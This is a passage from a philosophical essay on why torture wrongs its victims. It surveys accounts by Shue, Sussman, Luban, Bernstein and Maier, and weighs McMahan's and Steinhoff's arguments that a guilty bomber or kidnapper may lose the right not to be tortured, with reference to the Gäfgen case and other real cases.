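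Concealment is the one kind of damage that torture clearly causes. The Israeli interrogators lied in court about pressure they had used, and the judges in Algeria ignored injuries that soldiers had inflicted. Without the torture, they would have had nothing to lie about or ignore, though they might still have been dishonest about other matters.

A better test of the remaining claims would compare similar units within one police force or army, under the same laws and facing the same threat, where some began to torture and others did not. Researchers would need to know how the units behaved beforehand. They could then see whether the torturing units got worse at unrelated work, for example by giving more false evidence in ordinary trials or solving fewer crimes. They could also follow officers who transferred out of those units to see whether beatings increased in the units they joined. Secrecy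 makes this very difficult, because the units that torture most are also the most likely to falsify their records.

In 2019, Marie Ouellet and colleagues came close to such a test using complaints against Chicago police officers. Officers who had faced complaints together with colleagues known for excessive force were more likely to face excessive force complaints themselves later. This would be expected if brutality spreads between people who work together, but violent officers may also seek each other out, or their superiors may send them to the same districts. Excessive force in a street arrest is also usually very different from torture in a cell.

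## The wrong done to the victim

A judge in French Algeria recorded doctors' findings that prisoners bore marks of ill-treatment, and went on prosecuting the prisoners. His silence damaged the courts, but the prisoners had already been wronged before they reached him. Philosophers who hold victim-centred accounts try to explain that earlier wrong. They agree that the torturer wrongs his victim whatever happens afterwards, but disagree about whether he does so by causing pain, by attacking someone helpless, or by what he does to the victim's will or dignity.

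### Pain

The simplest explanation of why torture wrongs the victim is that it hurts terribly. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld writes that "we do not need a lengthy discourse on the immorality of torture" (*In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture*, 2008). One person holds another captive and makes him suffer terrible pain, which is wrong if anything is.

This reason applies whatever the torturer's aim, and it usually has great weight. It also covers methods that leave no mark. David Sussman points out in *"Torture Lite": A Response* (2009) that stress positions can cause pain as plainly physical as that of a burn, and that extreme sleep deprivation can kill within days. He thinks such deprivation is no more a borderline case of torture than starvation is.

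Pain alone does not explain why torture wrongs its victim. Seumas Miller imagines a climber who cuts off a companion's trapped arm on a remote mountain. The climber may cause as much agony as any torturer, but the companion has consented and the climber is trying to save his life. David Luban's *Pain and Powerlessness* gives the example of women who choose natural childbirth despite the pain and do not regard the experience as an evil.

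The cause of the pain matters too. In a chapter on torture and human dignity, Andreas Maier contrasts losing a fingernail to a falling brick with having an interrogator tear it out. The legal theorist William Twining argued that inhuman treatment does not depend on anyone's intention, since prisoners in a freezing jail suffer it even if the only cause is a lack of money. Twining is right about the jail, but Maier replies that torture, like lying, is something people can only do on purpose, and that this is part of what is wrong with it.

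In a blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that the harm to the victim cannot be what makes torture wrong. Someone who endured fifteen minutes of severe pain to escape a twenty-year prison sentence would not be irrational, so the sentence is probably the greater harm for that person. If torture were always wrong because of how much it harms people, long imprisonment would always be wrong too, and Pruss thinks it is not. The comparison is slightly unfair, because this person chooses the pain, and pain forced on someone by an enemy may be much worse. Still, some people would surely accept a few minutes of torture rather than twenty years in a cell. The amount of harm therefore cannot explain why a court may imprison a robber but not burn him.

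### Attacking the defenceless

The American philosopher Henry Shue looked to the victim's situation to explain why torture is wrong. His article *Torture* (1978) begins with an argument in favour of torture. Death usually harms a person more than a period of torture does, yet most people think soldiers may kill in a just war. If soldiers may do the greater harm, it seems that interrogators might sometimes do the lesser one.

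Shue replies that the amount of harm is not all that matters. An enemy soldier can shoot back, retreat or surrender, but by the time a torturer starts, the fight is over and the victim can do none of these things. Torture is therefore, in Shue's words, "a cruel assault upon the defenseless", which can make it worse than killing in battle even when it does less harm.

Pomona College's *Shue on Torture*, a set of teaching notes, raises a difficulty for Shue's argument. Armies may attack by surprise, and a soldier who dies asleep in his tent had no chance to defend himself. Perhaps soldiers may kill him because he is a threat, whether or not he can fight back. Shue could then restate his point, since the sleeping soldier will wake up and fight, while the prisoner is out of the fight. A captured bomber who will not say where his bomb is falls between the two. He cannot hurt his guards, but he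 is still taking part in something that threatens other people.

Shue himself considered an exception, that a prisoner is not completely defenceless if he can end the torture by doing what the interrogator asks. People whom a regime tortures to frighten others have no such way out, because the regime wants their suffering, not their answers. But Shue doubted that most prisoners under interrogation have a real way out either. An innocent prisoner has nothing to reveal, and a prisoner devoted to a cause can escape only by betraying it.

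Maier adds that a prisoner's escape from torture always depends on the torturer keeping his side of the bargain. In May 2007 soldiers and police in Bangladesh arrested Tasneem Khalil, a 26-year-old journalist who had reported on human rights abuses. They blindfolded him and beat him with batons near his kidneys. Khalil quickly decided to cooperate, apologised for whatever he had done and begged for mercy. They told him to write the confession they wanted. His ordeal lasted 22 hours, although he had been willing to do whatever they asked almost from the start.

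Khalil's case shows that a victim may be able to comply and still be helpless, so defencelessness applies to more cases of torture than Shue's exception suggests. Defencelessness makes deliberately inflicting pain worse, because the victim can do nothing about it. It is not a wrong by itself, since a patient under anaesthetic is also defenceless.

### Trust in the world

In 1943 the Nazis captured Jean Améry, an Austrian writer who had fled to Belgium. They shackled his hands behind his back, hung him by the shackles from an iron hook until his shoulders dislocated, and whipped him. The American philosopher J. M. Bernstein builds his account in *Torture* (2012) on Améry's description of this in *At the Mind's Limits* (1966).

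Améry thought that a prisoner loses trust in the world with the first blow. People ordinarily assume that others will respect the boundary of their skin, and that help will come if someone hurts them. When an official hits the prisoner, he realises that nobody will intervene. Améry compared this blow to rape. He also described how pain eventually reduced him to only a body, while the torturer seemed to have the power of a god. He believed the damage was permanent, writing that "whoever was tortured, stays tortured."

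Many survivors would recognise this, but Améry's loss of trust, like the sister's hurt over her diary, may result from the wrong rather than explain it. If the lasting damage were itself the wrong, torturers would wrong a resilient victim less than a fragile one, and would hardly wrong a victim they killed the same evening. Bernstein offers a better reading, in which the loss of trust is a discovery. The victim had relied on other people to treat his body as his own, and now he knows that somebody can simply refuse.

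Elaine Scarry, an American literary scholar, asks how torturers can ignore the pain they cause. In *The Body in Pain* (1985) she writes that "physical pain has no voice". The person who feels it cannot doubt it, but to anyone else it can seem remote. In a torture chamber, agony takes up all of the prisoner's attention while the man standing next to him feels none of it. Scarry argues that the torturer and his regime use this difference, treating the undeniable reality of the pain as if it were the reality of their own power.

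Scarry also thinks that interrogation misleads people about who is responsible. The torturer's question looks like his motive, so his cruelty seems to have a reason. The prisoner's answer looks like a betrayal, so he seems responsible for what happens to him. But she argues that intense pain has already destroyed everything he might have kept silent for, so he no longer has a cause or friends to betray in the ordinary sense. This is not true of every prisoner, since some keep their secrets through severe pain because they still care about their friends. Her argument is still a good reason not to blame those who talk.

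### Sussman: the will turned against itself

Sussman's *What's Wrong with Torture?* (2005) treats the sense of betrayal as the main clue to the wrong done to the victim. His account rests on Immanuel Kant's idea that we owe people respect because they can direct their lives by their own reason.

He begins with the victim's helplessness. The prisoner cannot escape, protect himself or hit back, and he has no way to make the torturer keep a promise. He is also in pain, which is more than a sensation he observes. Anyone in severe pain feels an urgent need to stop it, and that need arises in his own body and feelings.

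A torture victim's only hope of stopping the pain is to please the torturer, so his need for relief pushes him towards what the torturer wants. Because part of him now wants what his enemy wants, he does not experience this only as pressure from outside, as he would if someone were dragging him across a room. In a passage that Maier quotes, Sussman says that the victim experiences the torture as "something I do to myself".

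The victim feels both powerless and complicit in what the torturer does to her. Sussman calls this a forced self-betrayal. In the worst cases, the victim comes to see everything from the torturer's point of view, so that, in Sussman's words (quoted by Miller), "the only thing that matters to her is pleasing this other person".

Sussman argues that torture differs from other violence because it makes the victim take part in his own injury. A robber who threatens to shoot gives his victim a reason to hand over a wallet, but the victim can still think clearly about his own interests. A soldier who wounds an enemy may damage the enemy's ability to act, but does not make him take part in the injury. The torturer uses the victim's agency as his instrument, which on a Kantian view is a direct insult to that agency.

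Améry is an example of what Sussman means. He gave in quickly, but he had little to betray because he knew his comrades in the resistance only by false names. He still thought of himself as someone who would have been a traitor. Darius Rejali, in *Whom Do You Trust?*, observes that Améry asked what inside him had failed to resist, not how he had resisted. Scarry would say that Améry was making the mistake that interrogation leads its victims to make. Sussman can agree that Améry did nothing wrong, because he claims that the torturer forces the victim to feel like an accomplice.

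Maier objects that Sussman's account covers too much. A skilled interviewer who never raises his voice may also use a suspect's own thoughts and feelings against him to get him to reveal something he wanted to hide. But the suspect is not helpless in the way a torture victim is. He may regret afterwards that he talked, but he is not pleading with himself to give in while someone burns him. The account requires both helplessness and complicity, and the interviewer produces at most one.

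### Victims who never give in

Some victims do not collude with their torturers, or at least never give them what they want. James Finch told the police nothing, however hard they beat him. Miller also mentions Steve Biko, the South African anti-apartheid leader who died in 1977 after police beat him, and who seems to have been prepared to die rather than let them break his will. Both cases support Miller's view that torture does not require the victim to surrender completely.

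He is right about complete surrender, but Sussman can rely on something less. Finch may have refused to talk while his body urged him to give in. On this reading, the police wronged him by forcing him to struggle against himself, whether or not he talked. This is plausible for most victims who resist, but it would not cover someone who felt only contempt for his torturers and never wanted to give in. Such a victim may be rare, but the police would still have tortured him, and something other than complicity would have to explain why they wronged him.

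### Torture without questions

Guards who torture a prisoner as a punishment do not need his cooperation. McMahan therefore suggests that Sussman may have explained only what is wrong with torture used to get information or a confession. Maier makes the same objection about torture for terror or pleasure, where the torturer can go as far as he likes because he does not need his victim to be able to answer.

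In the last pages of his article, Sussman tries to extend his account to punitive torture. His remarks about pain give this some support. Even when guards ask no questions, a prisoner may beg, flatter them and search their faces for a sign of what would make them stop. Forced standing fits the account especially well, because the pain comes from the prisoner's own muscles as he tries to hold the position. His body seems to be punishing him, and his efforts to obey make the pain worse.

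McMahan finds this part of the article less convincing. He doubts that it could show that punitive torture is more seriously wrong than capital punishment, as Sussman's argument should if torture is worse than killing. A simpler problem is that guards can break a man's fingers one after another while he is gagged and cannot plead with them. He may still desperately wish to please them, but what they are doing does not depend on that wish. Sussman's account applies to some punitive torture because of how victims tend to react, whereas in interrogational torture the plan depends on that reaction.

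### A display of power

Luban thinks the wrong of torture lies in what the torturer communicates through pain. In *Pain and Powerlessness* he defines torture as "the assertion of unlimited power over absolute helplessness". The torturer makes this assertion by inflicting severe pain or suffering on someone in his custody, and he means the victim to understand it. Luban offers the definition to explain why governments ban torture more strictly than they ban killing. He does not intend it for courts, which could hardly prove that a policeman had meant to assert such power.

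Luban's idea comes partly from the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote that the sight of the instruments overcomes people who would have endured the pain itself, and that we dread being in another person's power more than we dread an equally painful disease. Luban infers that pain from a torturer has a meaning that pain from an illness lacks, which is that the torturer is everything and the victim is nothing.

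The message that the victim is worth nothing is false, since every human being has worth, but the torturer can wear him down until he believes it. Prolonged pain exhausts people's will and courage. Prisoners also lose touch with everyone who might remind them of their worth, and most of us depend heavily on other people to keep believing in it. On this view, being broken means accepting the message. Finch did not accept the police's message that he was in their power, but this is consistent with the view, because people can assert things that nobody believes.

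This account applies to punishment, terror and sadism as easily as to interrogation, but the message may not always be about unlimited power. The thief in Miller's example, who tells the police where he hid the goods, knows that they must release him after 24 hours and will do so. He and the police need not think their power is unlimited, but they are still torturing him. Luban would do better to say that a torturer displays complete power for as long as the torture lasts.

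Even an interrogator who only wants an address has to convey at least part of the message, because his prisoner must understand that the pain will go on until he answers. Luban's list of the evils of torture puts pain first, followed by others such as humiliation and the attack on the victim's will. This order seems right. People can insult one another in the same terms without torturing anyone, and the message is so terrible because the torturer delivers it by causing agony.

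### Dignity

Treaties and declarations usually condemn torture as a violation of human dignity. McMahan complains that the people who say this seldom explain it, and he calls dignity one of several "unexplicated and ultimately unserviceable notions" in the debate. He imagines officials who have captured a man guilty of a terrorist atrocity, reasonably believe that he knows about another attack, and want to know what they may do. He thinks that telling them torture disrespects human dignity would neither enlighten nor persuade them.

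Bernstein and Maier each supply the kind of explanation that McMahan finds missing, though neither mentions him. Bernstein holds that dignity is a status, like citizenship, which people have because others treat them as having it. In some medieval Italian republics only citizens had dignity, so officials normally tortured only foreigners and slaves. Bernstein thinks that modern societies extended this status to everyone, and that banning torture was one of the main ways they did so.

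Dignity depends on other people, so they can take it away. Bernstein observes that we have bodies, which we control, but we also are bodies, which can shake or cry out against our will. A torturer takes over that control and leaves his victim only the suffering. He treats the victim as less than human and makes him feel it. In a lecture published by Public Seminar, Bernstein adds that dignity is a person's worth as others see it and self-respect is the same worth as the person sees it, so the loss of one threatens the other.

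Bernstein claims that all modern torture has this dehumanising purpose, whatever the torturer says he wants. He argues that an interrogator cannot trust an answer while he suspects that the prisoner still has some will of his own. He cites the CIA's 1963 interrogation manual, which says that its techniques work by inducing "regression of the personality" until the prisoner becomes dependent and stops resisting. The psychoanalyst Marcelo Viñar, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, likewise defines modern torture by its goal of demolishing the person. But Bernstein's claim does not hold in every case. The Sydney police who beat the car thief could check what he said by looking for the car, and they had no reason to care whether he kept a will of his own once the child was safe.

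A more serious objection concerns people whom nobody recognises. If a person has dignity only because others grant it, a slave in a society that despises him has none, and his torturer takes nothing from him. That conclusion is plainly wrong. In the lecture Bernstein says that the human form itself calls for respect, so that even a corpse can lose its dignity through mistreatment. This helps, but it implies that we ought to recognise people even before anyone does, so recognition cannot be the whole source of their worth. It also seems wrong to say that Biko's torturers destroyed his dignity, since many people think that he kept it and that the police disgraced themselves.

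Maier's version avoids these difficulties. Friends owe each other things, such as help when needed, simply because they are friends. Maier thinks all persons likewise stand in a basic moral relationship, in which anyone can demand that others give their reasons for what they do to him. He calls this standing "human dignity". A torturer denies it by putting himself in a position where he can do anything to his victim without having to answer to him. The victim still has this standing, because he is still entitled to an explanation. The slave and Biko both had that entitlement, and their torturers wronged them by ignoring it.

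A torturer might, however, have reasons and state them. Maier imagines a kidnapper who has hidden his hostage where she will soon suffocate. A policeman torturing him could say that he will stop as soon as the kidnapper reveals the place, and that the kidnapper ought to reveal it anyway. Maier replies that the policeman cannot sincerely offer reasons to someone while denying his standing. This is hard to accept, because we can give people reasons while we use force on them, as police do when they explain an arrest to a struggling man. The policeman may also think he is treating the kidnapper as responsible for what he has done, and not as a thing.

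Maier sees that the hostage can also demand reasons, and that the policeman could not justify to her letting her die. He accepts that the policeman will fail to justify himself to someone whatever he does. He thinks torturing the kidnapper would remain abominable even if it were the best decision. So although Maier set out to show that torture can never be justified, he explains why it wrongs its victim more clearly than why it must never be done.

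### Torture and killing

Many people believe that torture is worse than killing. According to Miller, the philosopher Michael Davis says that if either torture or premature death is the greater evil, it is certainly torture, and Sussman says that the moral presumption against torturing seems stronger than the one against killing. Yet a short torture may harm its victim far less than death, since he might recover and live happily for another forty years that death would have taken from him.

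Miller thinks that being tortured is worse than not being alive for the same length of time, but that it does not follow that torture is worse than losing the rest of one's life. Torturing someone to death is clearly worse than simply murdering him, but in other cases, he thinks, whether torture is worse than murder depends on the details.

Torture seems worse than killing partly because people compare unlike cases. They often have in mind killing in war or self-defence, which they think is permissible. If a criminal were going to either kill an innocent hostage or hurt her very badly for ten minutes, most people would hope that he hurt her. McMahan points out that killing is often necessary to stop an attacker, whereas someone who can be tortured has usually been overpowered already. People therefore seldom have a good reason to torture, which may partly explain why torture seems worse in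 itself.

In war, soldiers may shoot an enemy but may not torture him for a few minutes to learn his unit's position, even if he would rather be tortured than die. Victim-centred accounts can respond to this in different ways. Shue can answer that the captured soldier is no longer fighting. Sussman can answer that shooting a soldier, unlike torturing him, does not make him an accomplice in his own violation. Bernstein says that a justified killing can respect an enemy as a human being, and that armies have sometimes honoured the enemy's dead, while a torturer has to attack his victim's human standing. But many killings lack this respect, because the killers despise and humiliate their victims.

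McMahan adds a distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Someone who kills an attacker removes the threat he poses, but an interrogator uses his prisoner as a means of removing a threat. Many philosophers think it is worse to use people in this way than to harm them equally while removing a threat they pose. If so, interrogational torture might be wrong in some cases where killing would be right, even if the torture did less harm. McMahan thinks this distinction matters mainly when the victim is innocent.

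To separate the pain of torture from what torturers do with it, McMahan imagines a device that causes disabling pain from a distance. A man is about to kill an innocent child, and a passer-by who cannot physically stop him points the device at him. The man falls to the ground, and the passer-by keeps him there in the most intense pain possible for a quarter of an hour while the child gets away. McMahan calls this purely defensive torture. He thinks using the device would be better than killing the man if both would save the child equally well.

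The example counts against the view that inflicting extreme pain is always worse than killing. It also falls outside Sussman's account, because the passer-by wants nothing from the man and makes no use of his will. Some philosophers would deny that this is torture. Miller excludes a similar case, the woman who bites her rapist until he lets go, and Luban's definition applies only to people whom the torturer already controls. But even if the case is not torture, it is a problem for the view that pain alone makes torture wrong. On that view, a quarter of an hour of the same pain should be equally hard to justify in a cell and in the street. It seems easier to justify in the street, because the man is attacking a child and the pain stops him.

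### Torture for every purpose

The device can also test the limits of the other accounts. Suppose a cruel man points it at a stranger through a wall, for fun, and the stranger thinks he has suddenly fallen ill. Nobody has asked the stranger for anything, so he cannot feel that he is betraying himself. He receives no message about anyone's power, and he will keep his trust in other people. The cruel man has still done him a terrible wrong. Maier can say that the man owes the stranger an explanation and is hiding from him, but a thief also hides from the person he robs, so this does not explain why the wrong is so much worse than theft. The obvious explanation is that the man deliberately causes agony to someone who can do nothing to prevent it.

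Shue's idea combined with the plainest one therefore applies to torture for any purpose. It covers the innocent man who knows nothing, the kidnapper's hostage and the guards' prisoners, and the wrong remains even if the torture is kept secret or the victim answers truthfully. Maier's account applies as widely, and so does Luban's wherever the torturer wants his victim to know who is hurting him, as nearly all torturers do. Sussman's account applies most clearly to interrogation, where it identifies a further wrong, since the interrogator tries to make his prisoner help him. Punitive torture is no milder, because a prisoner whose guards want only to punish him has nothing to offer them, while a prisoner under interrogation may hope that something he says will end the pain.

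## Whether a guilty person can lose the right not to be tortured

Most people think that a man about to murder a child loses his right not to be killed if nothing else will stop him. A bomber who has hidden his bomb and will not say where it is might similarly lose his right not to be tortured. Torturing him would then not wrong him, so a victim-centred account would give no reason against it, even if it explained why torturing other people wrongs them.

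### McMahan's argument

McMahan thinks that a bomber can lose this right, and he starts from the man who is about to murder the child. By his own choice, this man has made it certain that either he or the child will die. Since he is to blame for the danger, justice requires that the harm fall on him. McMahan reasons about the bomber in the same way:

1. The bomber planted the bomb and refuses to help anyone disarm it. Because of this, either many innocent people will die or the police must torture him.
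2. Some harm is now unavoidable, so justice requires that it fall on the person responsible and not on people who have done nothing.
3. He can avoid the torture at any moment by revealing where the bomb is, which he ought to do anyway.
4. If he stays silent and the police torture him, he therefore has no justified complaint. He has lost his right against it, and they do not wrong him.

McMahan says that the bomber is liable to torture, not that he deserves it. If someone deserves to suffer, his suffering is good in itself, and McMahan does not believe that anyone can deserve torture. Liability is more like that of a careless driver who dents a neighbour's car. Somebody has to pay for the repair, and it is fairer that the driver does, but his loss is not good in itself. The bomber is liable to torture only if it is necessary. If the police could find the bomb by searching his flat, or if he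 had already told them where it was, torturing him would wrong him as it would wrong anyone else.

Unlike the murderer's attack, the bomber's seems to be over, but McMahan does not think this matters. He imagines a poisoner who has given someone a slow-acting poison and refuses to hand over the only antidote. If the victim killed him to get it, that would seem to be self-defence, but killing an uninvolved stranger who owned the only antidote would not. McMahan admits that some people will see no difference, since both men are now merely withholding an antidote. He replies that it is unimportant whether we call the killing defence, because the poisoner is liable through his responsibility for the threat, whenever he created it.

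### The bomber's child

Defenders of torture usually offer a lesser-evil justification in the ticking-bomb case. McMahan accepts that it succeeds if enough lives are at stake, but he thinks liability better explains why the police may torture the bomber. Suppose they could make him talk much sooner by torturing his small child in front of him, and that this would cause less suffering overall. If only the amount of suffering mattered, they might be required to torture the child. McMahan finds this clearly wrong, and liability explains why, since only the bomber is responsible for the bomb.

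The two justifications differ most when little is at stake. If the terrorist's earlier actions will cause one innocent person to be tortured unless somebody tortures the terrorist equally badly, McMahan thinks it would be permissible to torture him, although this prevents no more suffering than it causes. But it would be wrong to torture the terrorist's child, even to spare the innocent person something worse. Only a far greater disaster, such as a city being destroyed, could override the child's right, and the child would still have been wronged. Liability therefore protects the child better than a simple comparison of harms does, but it protects the terrorist much less than a lesser-evil justification with a high threshold does.

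### Steinhoff's argument from self-defence

Uwe Steinhoff, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, defends torture more readily than McMahan does. In *Torture – The Case for Dirty Harry and against Alan Dershowitz* (2006), he argues that most people would rather endure a limited period of torture than die, so if we may kill an attacker to save his victim, we should also be allowed to do something less harmful to him for the same purpose.

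In *Legitimating Torture?* (2017), Gerald Lang reconstructs this argument through a series of poisoning cases. A woman may kill a man to stop him from poisoning her. If he has already poisoned her and has the antidote, it seems she may torture him until he gives it up. Since others may defend her too, a passer-by could torture him on her behalf. A policeman who tortures a bomber to find his bomb seems to be doing much the same thing.

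Steinhoff also claims that the silent bomber is still attacking. Fried's *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review of Steinhoff's 2013 book, quotes him as writing that an action is complete only at "the last point where one could have prevented the intended effect". Ordinary duties give this some support. A driver has to keep steering a car he has set moving, and if he lets go of the wheel, he cannot excuse himself by saying that he did nothing. The bomber likewise has a duty to stop what he has started, a duty that an uninvolved person who knew about the bomb would not have.

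Steinhoff thinks the objection that torture is unreliable fails, because people may defend themselves even with poor weapons. He imagines a gun that causes an attacker unbearable pain whenever it hits him but disables him in time only once in a million shots. He sees no reason why the victim should not use it. This is persuasive while the attacker is firing at her and she has no better weapon. It is less persuasive for a policeman who is in no danger himself. At those odds he would almost certainly cause terrible pain for nothing, and he might reasonably doubt that so small a hope justified it.

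### Two German kidnappings

Steinhoff's interest in torture began with a real case. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, lured Jakob von Metzler, an 11-year-old from a banking family, into his flat and suffocated him. He demanded a ransom of one million euros. Police watched him collect the money and arrested him on 30 September. They found half the money in his flat and a note about planning the crime. Gäfgen told them that two other men were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

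Early the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and, if necessary, to have it inflicted. His heads of department had repeatedly opposed this and wanted to question Gäfgen further and confront him with the boy's family. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was on his way to hurt him, and after about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body. Gäfgen said that the officer had also hit and shaken him, which the German government denied. Daschner recorded his order in the police file the same day, explaining that he had meant only to save the boy's life. These details come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010).

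In July 2003 a Frankfurt court sentenced Gäfgen to life imprisonment for murder. It had excluded everything he told investigators after the threat, but he confessed again at his trial. In December 2004 the same court convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. The judges rejected the defence of necessity because German constitutional law does not allow human dignity to be weighed against any other interest. But they accepted that the two men had wanted only to save the child, and imposed suspended fines of 3,600 and 10,800 euros.

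Gäfgen then took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2010 its Grand Chamber ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment but not severe enough to be torture, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*. It also held that the prohibition of both has no exceptions, even when another person's life is at risk. It found that Gäfgen was still a victim, because Germany had neither compensated him nor adequately punished the officers, but that his trial had been fair. The ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010) reports that the judges split eleven to six on both his treatment and his trial.

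In the Mook case of 1988, German police beat a kidnapper until he told them where he had hidden a child in a wooden box, and they rescued the child. As Fried describes it, this case fits Steinhoff's argument much better than the Daschner case does, because the child was alive and the kidnapper's silence was keeping him in danger. In the Daschner case, Gäfgen's silence could not have been a continuing attack, since the boy was already dead. Steinhoff's favourite fictional example, the film *Dirty Harry*, has the same problem. He remembers a detective saving a kidnapped girl by standing on the kidnapper's wounded leg, but in the film the police find her dead.

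The Danish anti-torture institute DIGNITY's *Torture can never be justified* quotes the legal scholar Natasa Mavronicola, who says of the Frankfurt case that Jakob had no right to have anyone tortured for his sake, so his rights did not conflict with Gäfgen's. McMahan and Steinhoff can accept that Jakob had no such right. They claim only that a kidnapper may have lost his right not to be tortured, and a person can lose a right without anyone else gaining a right to have him harmed.

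### The car thief and the trapped child

Another real example is the Sydney car thief who would not say where he had left a sleeping child. The police had good evidence against him, because a camera had filmed the theft and he had property from the car in his pockets. They told him that in twenty minutes the child would be dead or brain-damaged. They offered to charge him only with taking the car, then threatened him with manslaughter if the child died. He kept saying "It wasn't me", and they beat him until he gave in.

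In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller argues that this beating had a substantial moral justification. The police reasonably believed that it would probably save a life and knew that nothing else would. The danger to the innocent child was immediate, and the thief was at fault because he had caused it and was refusing to let the police end it.

The thief is less clearly liable than the bomber, because he set out to steal a car, not to hurt anyone. McMahan thinks responsibility comes in degrees, and the thief's liability must rest largely on what he did after the police told him about the child. By then he knew a few words would save the child, and he chose to protect himself. That seems enough to make him liable to something. Whether the beating was necessary is harder to judge. The thief had reached a railway station within about twenty minutes, and Blackler, the former officer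 who tells the story, does not say whether anyone was searching the streets around it.

### Whether a captive is still attacking

Whitley Kaufman, a philosopher who rejects the self-defence argument for torture, thinks a captured bomber is a guilty bystander and no longer an aggressor. Self-defence permits force that wards off an attack, but torture uses a person as a tool for preventing harm. Kaufman adds that the police could torture the bomber's wife or child for the same purpose, which suggests that the force is not directed at an attacker.

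Steinhoff's reply, *Torture Can Be Self-Defense* (2008), quotes Kaufman's concession that a kidnapper is an aggressor for as long as he holds his hostage. Steinhoff points out that putting the kidnapper in a cell does not free the hostage. He also argues that the remark about the wife and child, if it were sound, would rule out ordinary self-defence too. If a gunman is shooting at a woman, she might save herself by shooting his daughter, if he would then rush the daughter to hospital, but shooting the gunman is still self-defence. Steinhoff seems right on both points, and a captive who can stop a bomb by speaking is not in the same position as a bystander.

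Miller objects to comparing torture with self-defence. Killing a gunman ends the threat he poses, but torturing a bomber does not disarm his bomb. The bomber must tell the truth, and somebody must then reach the bomb in time. Miller also thinks that torture is rarely a response to an immediate threat. There is no time to torture a suicide bomber who is about to detonate, and if a bomb is set for next week, there is time for other methods, such as intercepting calls by the bomber's accomplices.

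Miller admits exceptions, including his own example of the car thief. His objections work better against making torture as lawful as self-defence than against McMahan's argument, which requires torture to be necessary and proportionate but not literally defensive. Because inflicting pain may not lead to a rescue, these conditions are hard but not impossible to meet.

Fried raises a different difficulty for Steinhoff, who relies on such cases being very rare. In war, a captured officer may know about an attack that will kill civilians. If his silence counts as a continuing attack, hundreds or thousands of prisoners might be liable to torture. McMahan's argument has a similar consequence whenever the officer shares responsibility for an unjust attack. This does not refute either argument, but both would permit torture in far more cases than the few famous examples.

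### Using a guilty person

Sussman's account of torture as forced self-betrayal suggests another reply to McMahan, that some ways of using a person are unacceptable whatever he has done. Sussman himself leaves open whether torture is always wrong. McMahan answers that this reply does not take the bomber seriously as a responsible agent. The bomber has freely put others in a position where they must either turn his will against itself or let him murder people, and he can avoid being an accomplice in his own violation by doing his duty.

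Lang argues that, even on this answer, the interrogational torturer is using a person as well as removing a threat. Suppose that the poisoner keeps fainting under torture. Anyone defending himself against an ordinary attacker would be glad if the attacker passed out, but the torturer has to revive the poisoner and keep him alive, because he needs him. Lang thinks that only the poisoner's past wrongdoing could allow the torturer to use him. This makes the torture resemble punishment, and few people would accept torture as a punishment.

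Steinhoff imagines a thief who steals medicine that its owner needs within minutes to stay alive. The owner catches him and twists his arm until he hands it over. The owner is using the thief rather than punishing him, and hardly anyone would object. So wrongdoers can be liable to be used in some ways.

It does not follow that the guilty can be liable to every kind of harm. McMahan's four steps would also apply to raping the bomber if only that would make him talk, since nothing in them is specific to torture. Many people who would accept torture in this situation would still say that rape wronged him. McMahan could reply that this reaction comes from suspicion of anyone willing to do it, or he could accept that the bomber is liable to be raped. But if the reaction is sound, a person does not lose every right merely because he could avoid the harm by doing what he ought to do. Anyone who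 finds Sussman's comparison of torture with rape convincing then has a reason to think that the bomber also keeps his right not to be tortured.

### Mistakes about guilt

All these arguments assume that the police have the right person. If interrogators use torture to search 1,000 prisoners for one with a secret, most of the people they torture will know nothing. McMahan agrees that torturing an innocent man wrongs him, even if the police had good reason to suspect him.

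McMahan distinguishes this from a mistake about what a terrorist knows. Suppose several people filmed a man throwing a grenade into a school bus, and the police later caught him entering a crowded restaurant with bombs under his coat. They reasonably believe he knows about another attack, but there is no such plan, or he doesn't know about it. McMahan thinks that torturing him would still be objectively wrong, since it could do no good, but that it might not wrong him. It is his own fault that the police believe he is a threat, and he cannot reasonably expect them to accept his denials.

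This is the weakest part of McMahan's case. The bomber had no complaint partly because he could end the torture by doing his duty. The man who attacked the bus has nothing to reveal, so he cannot make it stop. He is to blame for the suspicion against him, but it is much harder to believe that he has therefore lost all protection against torture he cannot escape.

Steinhoff goes further. He thinks that a man who is surrounded by bomb-making equipment and falsely boasts that he has planted a bomb to kill children is liable to torture. In a footnote he reports McMahan's reply that the man cannot complain but is not liable, because torturing him serves no purpose. Steinhoff answers that if the man cannot complain, nobody has wronged him, and that this is more or less what liability means. In a real case, Gäfgen misled the police in this way by pretending that the boy was alive. Both philosophers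 could say that he had little ground to complain about the threat of torture, but the European Court of Human Rights held that he was a victim of it.

Steinhoff also thinks that belonging to a terrorist group can make someone liable to torture even if he doesn't know where the bomb is. He compares such a member to an unarmed man in a mob who is urging the others to kill a woman. If she can save herself only by throwing a grenade, Steinhoff thinks she may kill him. But the man in the mob is helping to cause a killing as it happens, while a member of a terrorist group may have done much less. The police may also be wrong about who belongs to the group, as the CIA was about two of its detainees.

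### What remains of the victim-centred account

If McMahan is right, the victim-centred account must be qualified to say that torture wrongs its victim unless he has made himself liable to it. An account of why killing is wrong needs the same qualification, and nobody concludes from this that murderers do not wrong their victims. The qualified account still condemns the torture of the innocent man who knows nothing and of the kidnapper's hostage. It also condemns guards who torture prisoners to punish them or to terrify others, even if some of the prisoners have committed dreadful crimes, because hurting them does not prevent a harm the prisoners are about to cause. Torture would wrong even the guilty bomber if it continued after he had told the truth or caused more pain than was needed.

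But the account does not imply that the police acted wrongly if they tortured him only until he told them where the bomb was. Anyone who thinks they did would need a reason that does not depend on his rights. McMahan gives such a reason for banning torture by law, since he thinks any legal permission to torture would lead to far more unjustified torture than justified torture.

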